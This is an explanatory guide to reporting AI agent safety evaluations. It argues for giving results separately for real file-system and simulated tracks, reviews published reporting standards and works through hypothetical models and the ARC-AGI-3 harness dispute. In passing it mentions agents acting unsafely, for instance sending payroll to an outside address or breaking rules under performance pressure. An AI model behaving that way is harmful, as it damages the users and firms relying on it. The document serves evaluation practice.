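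The evaluator should next state who wrote the tasks, what material they started from, and whether anyone who does this kind of work checked the tasks. The evaluator should then give the number of distinct tasks separately from the number of runs, and the number of templates if the tasks are variants of them.

Reports need to state how many runs were excluded for each model on each track. Suppose an evaluator attempts 43 file-system runs with a model. Three crash and are excluded, and 12 of the other 40 are unsafe, so the unsafe rate among scored runs is 30%. If all three crashed runs had been safe, the rate would be 28%, and if all three had been unsafe, it would be 35%. A report can give that range in one sentence, which lets readers judge whether the crashes matter.

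The scoring entry should identify the script or judge that decides what is unsafe and give its error rate. The evaluator should also record the agent software, the exact model version and the dates of the runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that some providers change the model behind a service without notice. If the file-system runs took place in March and the simulated ones in June, part of the gap between the tracks could come from such a change.

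### The finished table

Here is the result for models A and B, with some hypothetical details about the tracks filled in:

| | File-system tasks (primary track) | Simulated scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Real shell and files in a container | Language model writes the tool replies |
| Source of tasks | Written by hand | Generated from 96 templates |
| Distinct tasks | 40 | 960 variants |
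| Runs per model | 40 | 960 |
| Excluded runs | None | None |
| Scoring | Language-model judge, checked against the disk | Same judge, with no disk to check |
| Model A, unsafe rate | 30% (18.1–45.4) | 5.0% (3.8–6.6) |
| Model B, unsafe rate | 10% (4.0–23.1) | 7.9% (6.4–9.8) |
| A minus B | 20 points (3 to 37) | −2.9 points (−5.1 to −0.7) |

The 95% intervals in brackets treat all runs as independent. If runs from the same template had a correlation of 0.3, the intervals for the simulated track would widen to 2.9–8.4% for A and 5.2–11.9% for B.

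The table compares the models only within a track, so a reader can see that A did worse on files and better in simulation, without wondering whether one model had more of the hard tasks.

If the evaluator wants a combined figure, it comes after the table. The firm weights file tasks at 70% and e-mail and calendar work at 30%, which gives combined rates of 22.5% (12.6–32.4) for A and 9.4% (2.8–15.9) for B. The difference is 13 points, with an interval from 1 to 25.

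The evaluator should report how much the assumptions would have to change to alter the result. B stays ahead as long as file tasks make up more than about 13% of the work. It also stays ahead unless the simulator errors are very large. With the 70/30 weights and A's simulated rate left at 5%, B's true rate on e-mail and calendar work would have to be about 52%, instead of 7.9%, for the models to tie. These two checks vary one assumption at a time and ignore the sampling error in the file-system rates, which is a larger source of uncertainty than either assumption.

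The summary sentence matters more than the table, because many people will read nothing else. This is a bad one:

> Across 1,000 realistic and simulated tasks, model A was safer than model B, with an unsafe rate of 6% compared with 8%.

Every number in it is correct. But "realistic" describes only 4% of the runs, and "safer" has no setting attached, so the firm would take it as advice about its drive. A better version is:

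> On 40 file-system tasks, model A acted unsafely in 30% of runs (95% interval 18–45%) and model B in 10% (4–23%). But in 960 simulated scenarios, A had the lower rate (5.0%, compared with 7.9% for B).

Even a headline has room to name the track, as in "Model B acted unsafely less often than A on real files."

### Readers who want one number

Buyers and journalists often want one number per model, and a table with two rates and two intervals for each may not seem like an answer to them. This is reasonable, since a firm buying one agent needs to know which to choose.

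A leaderboard can rank models by a single number without averaging the tracks. It can sort them by their primary-track rate, which is 30% for A and 10% for B, and show the simulated rate in the next column.

The headline figure now rests on 40 runs, so its interval is wide. A reader who finds it too wide should ask for more file-system tasks. The simulated results can still change the decision. If B had sent the payroll to an outside address in one of the 960 scenarios, the firm would need to read that transcript before buying B, whatever the rates were.

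Often the firm needs to know whether a model meets a limit more than how it ranks. Suppose the firm will accept unsafe behaviour in at most 5% of jobs on the drive. A fails because its whole file-system interval is above 5%. B's interval runs from 4.0% to 23.1%, so the results don't establish that B meets the limit. This track is too small to establish that for any model, because the Wilson interval for zero failures in 40 runs still reaches 8.8%. On the pooled figures, B would clearly fail with an interval of 6.5–9.8%, while A would look borderline at 4.7–7.6%.

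### What published standards require

Li and colleagues end their survey with a minimum reporting standard for agent safety benchmarks. It has eight items:

- the threat model and how much authority the agent has
- the environment's fidelity (synthetic, emulated, containerized or live)
- a metric that combines safety with usefulness
- how often the agent refuses harmless tasks
- harm scores weighted by severity
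- variation between repeated runs, with 95% confidence intervals
- how the evaluators checked any language-model judge
- the correlation with benchmarks of general capability

The second item helps most with pooled reports, because an evaluator with two tracks would have to write down two categories, and the reader would at least know that the score mixes them. But the standard treats a benchmark as having one environment and doesn't require a separate result for each track, so the evaluator should apply all eight items to each track.

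Combining safety with usefulness in one metric is different from averaging over tracks, because an evaluator can calculate the combined metric on each track separately. Such a metric also keeps an agent that does nothing from ranking first. One example in the survey is Completion under Policy, from a benchmark of web tasks, which credits an agent for completing a task within the rules. On average, it was less than two thirds of the ordinary completion rate.

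Few benchmarks meet the standard so far. Of the 40 in the survey, 24 measure only safety and two weight harm by severity. Of all 45 works the survey covers, 26 omit basic details such as the number of tasks or tools. Without the number of tasks, a reader can't work out what share of a pooled score comes from each track.

The other main standard is the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, from the Kang Lab at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC). Thirteen of its items concern reporting. Several are about openness, such as publishing the tasks and evaluation software. Under the checklist, developers should also state what capability the benchmark measures and whether it evaluates a model or a whole agent system. They should estimate the effect of any flaws they can't remove, give a measure of statistical uncertainty, and report results for people and for a trivial agent, such as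 one that does nothing.

None of the 13 items mentions separate tracks. A report could satisfy the item on uncertainty by giving the pooled 6.0% and its interval of 4.7–7.6%. The item on what the benchmark measures would be harder to satisfy honestly, because the author would have to explain what the mixture of tracks represents.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, graded ten well-known benchmarks against the checklist, and none met every reporting item. MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, met 12 of the 13 and lacked only the result for a trivial agent, while SWE-bench Verified met four.

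Their findings also give a practical reason to report results separately. In OSWorld's Chrome section, 13 of the 46 tasks had stopped working properly because websites had changed since the benchmark's release. If that section's score is reported separately, readers can set it aside without waiting for someone to recalculate the overall score.

### Benchmarks that keep results apart

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard brings together nine benchmarks in web navigation, programming, scientific research and customer service. For the first version, Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models, now superseded, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They report accuracy on each benchmark and plot it against cost, so a buyer can decide whether higher accuracy is worth the extra money. On ScienceAgentBench, for example, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost.

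An evaluator could plot two tracks the same way, with the file-system rate on one axis and the simulated rate on the other. Any model that does worse than another on both could then be eliminated without weighting the tracks. Models A and B would both remain. Model D would correctly rank above C because its rates were lower on both tracks, even though its pooled rate was higher.

The leaderboard also handles exclusions well. Kapoor and colleagues found from the logs that one agent program for an airline service benchmark was affected by leaked data. They excluded its results and noted this in the paper, next to the list of agent programs.

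*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from a different field, has two tracks much like those in the evaluation of A and B. It tests whether language models can predict how a particular person thinks about healthcare, surveillance and zoning. The conference abstract describes a human track, which gathers ecologically valid data from people thinking aloud, and a synthetic track for scale and systematic stress tests. The main results in the full paper come from the human data, so the human track is in effect the primary one.

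That choice left the researchers with a small sample. They kept 54 of more than 120 participants after quality checks, and they measured human consistency using 13 people who answered the questions again two weeks later. The paper reports all these numbers and estimates uncertainty by resampling whole participants, because one person's answers are not independent of each other.

*HugAgent* reports an overall score and separate results for its two tasks. It has 356 questions about what a person currently believes and 1,386 about how new information would change that person's views. Pooling the questions would give the second task about 80% of the weight, so the overall score averages the two task scores instead. The separate results are more informative than a pooled or averaged score. The best models were 7 to 9 points less accurate than people at inferring current beliefs, and the gap was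 larger for predicting changes.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of general reasoning, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with another.

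The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions, using features that OpenAI designed. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness measures how models compare under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model performs with its own provider's tools.

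The games are the same in both cases, so realism does not explain the gap. The reporting problem is still the same as with two tracks, because the average of the two scores, 81.3%, would describe neither set of conditions. ARC Prize has committed to putting both results on its leaderboard with clear labels.

It also published the scores at each level of reasoning effort, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
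|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each headline score is the best in its column, so the two come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap is 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 points at the high setting, which readers can't work out from the headline scores alone.

Labels help only if people copy them when they quote a score. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% in a sentence that doesn't name the harness. An article on the technology news site TNW, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, describes how widely the press then compared that figure with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness. TNW admits that it made the same mistake in its own launch coverage.

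Sol would probably have scored higher with similar features. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that Sol improved greatly with retained reasoning and condensed long sessions. The error therefore made Astra's improvement over Sol look bigger than the evidence supports, although the improvement is still very large in the fair comparison.

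A label in a separate column is easy to lose when someone copies a number into an article. Writing the label next to the score wherever it appears, as in "62.7% (Standard harness)" or, for model A, "30% on file-system tasks", makes that less likely.

Published scores can also change. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement and found five altered figures. One was Astra's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI suggested that companies should say what changed whenever they revise a figure. A report with several tracks should include a dated note of which track's results changed and why.

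### Auditing a pooled figure

Suppose a report gives only model A's pooled result, 60 unsafe runs out of 1,000, and the number of file-system runs, 40. The 60 failures could include none or all of those 40 runs, so the file-system failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The simulated track must have had between 20 and 60 failures in 960 runs, a rate of 2.1% to 6.3%.

The same calculation works for any track:

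highest possible rate = pooled rate / track's share of the runs

lowest possible rate = (pooled rate − other tracks' share of the runs) / track's share of the runs

A result above 100% counts as 100%, and one below zero counts as zero. For A's file-system track, the first formula gives 6% / 4%, or 150%, so the pooled score is compatible with any file-system rate. Even a pooled rate of 1% would allow a file-system rate of up to 25%.

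Pooling is easy to miss when the parts are the same size. In their own tests, Li and colleagues give each model one overall rate on ODCV-Bench, which runs every scenario in two versions. One explicitly instructs the agent to achieve an outcome, and the other only pressures it to meet a performance target. GPT-5.4's overall rate is 24%, but with about 40 runs in each condition, its rate under pressure could be anywhere from 0% to about 48%. Grok 4.20's overall rate of 67% is more informative, because it implies a rate of at least about 34% in each condition. The survey notes that some models behave worse under pressure than under instruction, so the separate rates matter to anyone whose staff work to targets.

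Sometimes a reader can recover the track rates exactly. Suppose a report gives both a pooled score of 6.0% and a macro-average of 17.5% for A. If f is the file-system rate and s is the simulated rate, then:

0.04f + 0.96s = 6.0%

0.5f + 0.5s = 17.5%

The only solution is f = 30% and s = 5%. With both averages rounded to one decimal place, f is accurate to within about 0.2 points. This method works for two tracks whenever the two averages use different known weights.

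Readers can infer from the width of a confidence interval how the evaluator counted the runs. For a rate p and a margin of error d, the implied number of independent runs is roughly 3.84 × p × (1 − p) / d². A's pooled interval of 4.7–7.6% has a margin of about 1.45 points, which gives about 1,030 runs. That is close to the actual 1,000, so the evaluator must have treated every run as independent. If the methods section mentions 96 templates, the interval is probably too narrow.

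### What to request from the authors

The smallest useful request is four numbers per model: the unsafe runs and total runs on each track. These counts reveal nothing about the tasks, so authors can share them even if they have to keep the tasks secret. A fuller request would include:

- a file with one row per run, giving the model, track, task, template, repeat number and result
- whether the agent completed each task
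- all attempted runs, with the reason for each exclusion
- the scoring scripts or the judge's instructions, and any checks of their accuracy
- the agent software, model version and dates for each track
- any plan from before the runs that names the primary track and the weights
- transcripts of the file-system runs, or at least of those scored as unsafe

Readers have reason to ask for the row for each run even when the report already separates the tracks. Model A failed 12 of the 40 file-system tasks and model B failed four. If B's four are all among A's 12, the models differ on eight tasks, all in B's favour, and the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.008. If the models failed different tasks, they differ on 16, 12 of them in B's favour, and the p-value is 0.08. The track rates are the same in both cases, so a reader who has only the rates can't tell how strong the evidence against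 A is.

Authors sometimes leave out even basic counts. TNW quotes Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who found that OpenAI's documentation for Astra omitted the number of test items in an internal hallucination benchmark. Without that number, a reader can't calculate an interval for the score.

If the firm gets no answer about the pooled report on model A, it can still use the report's 6.0% as a rough guide to A's behaviour in simulation, where the rate must be between 2.1% and 6.3%. To estimate A's behaviour on the shared drive, the firm would have to run its own file-system tasks.
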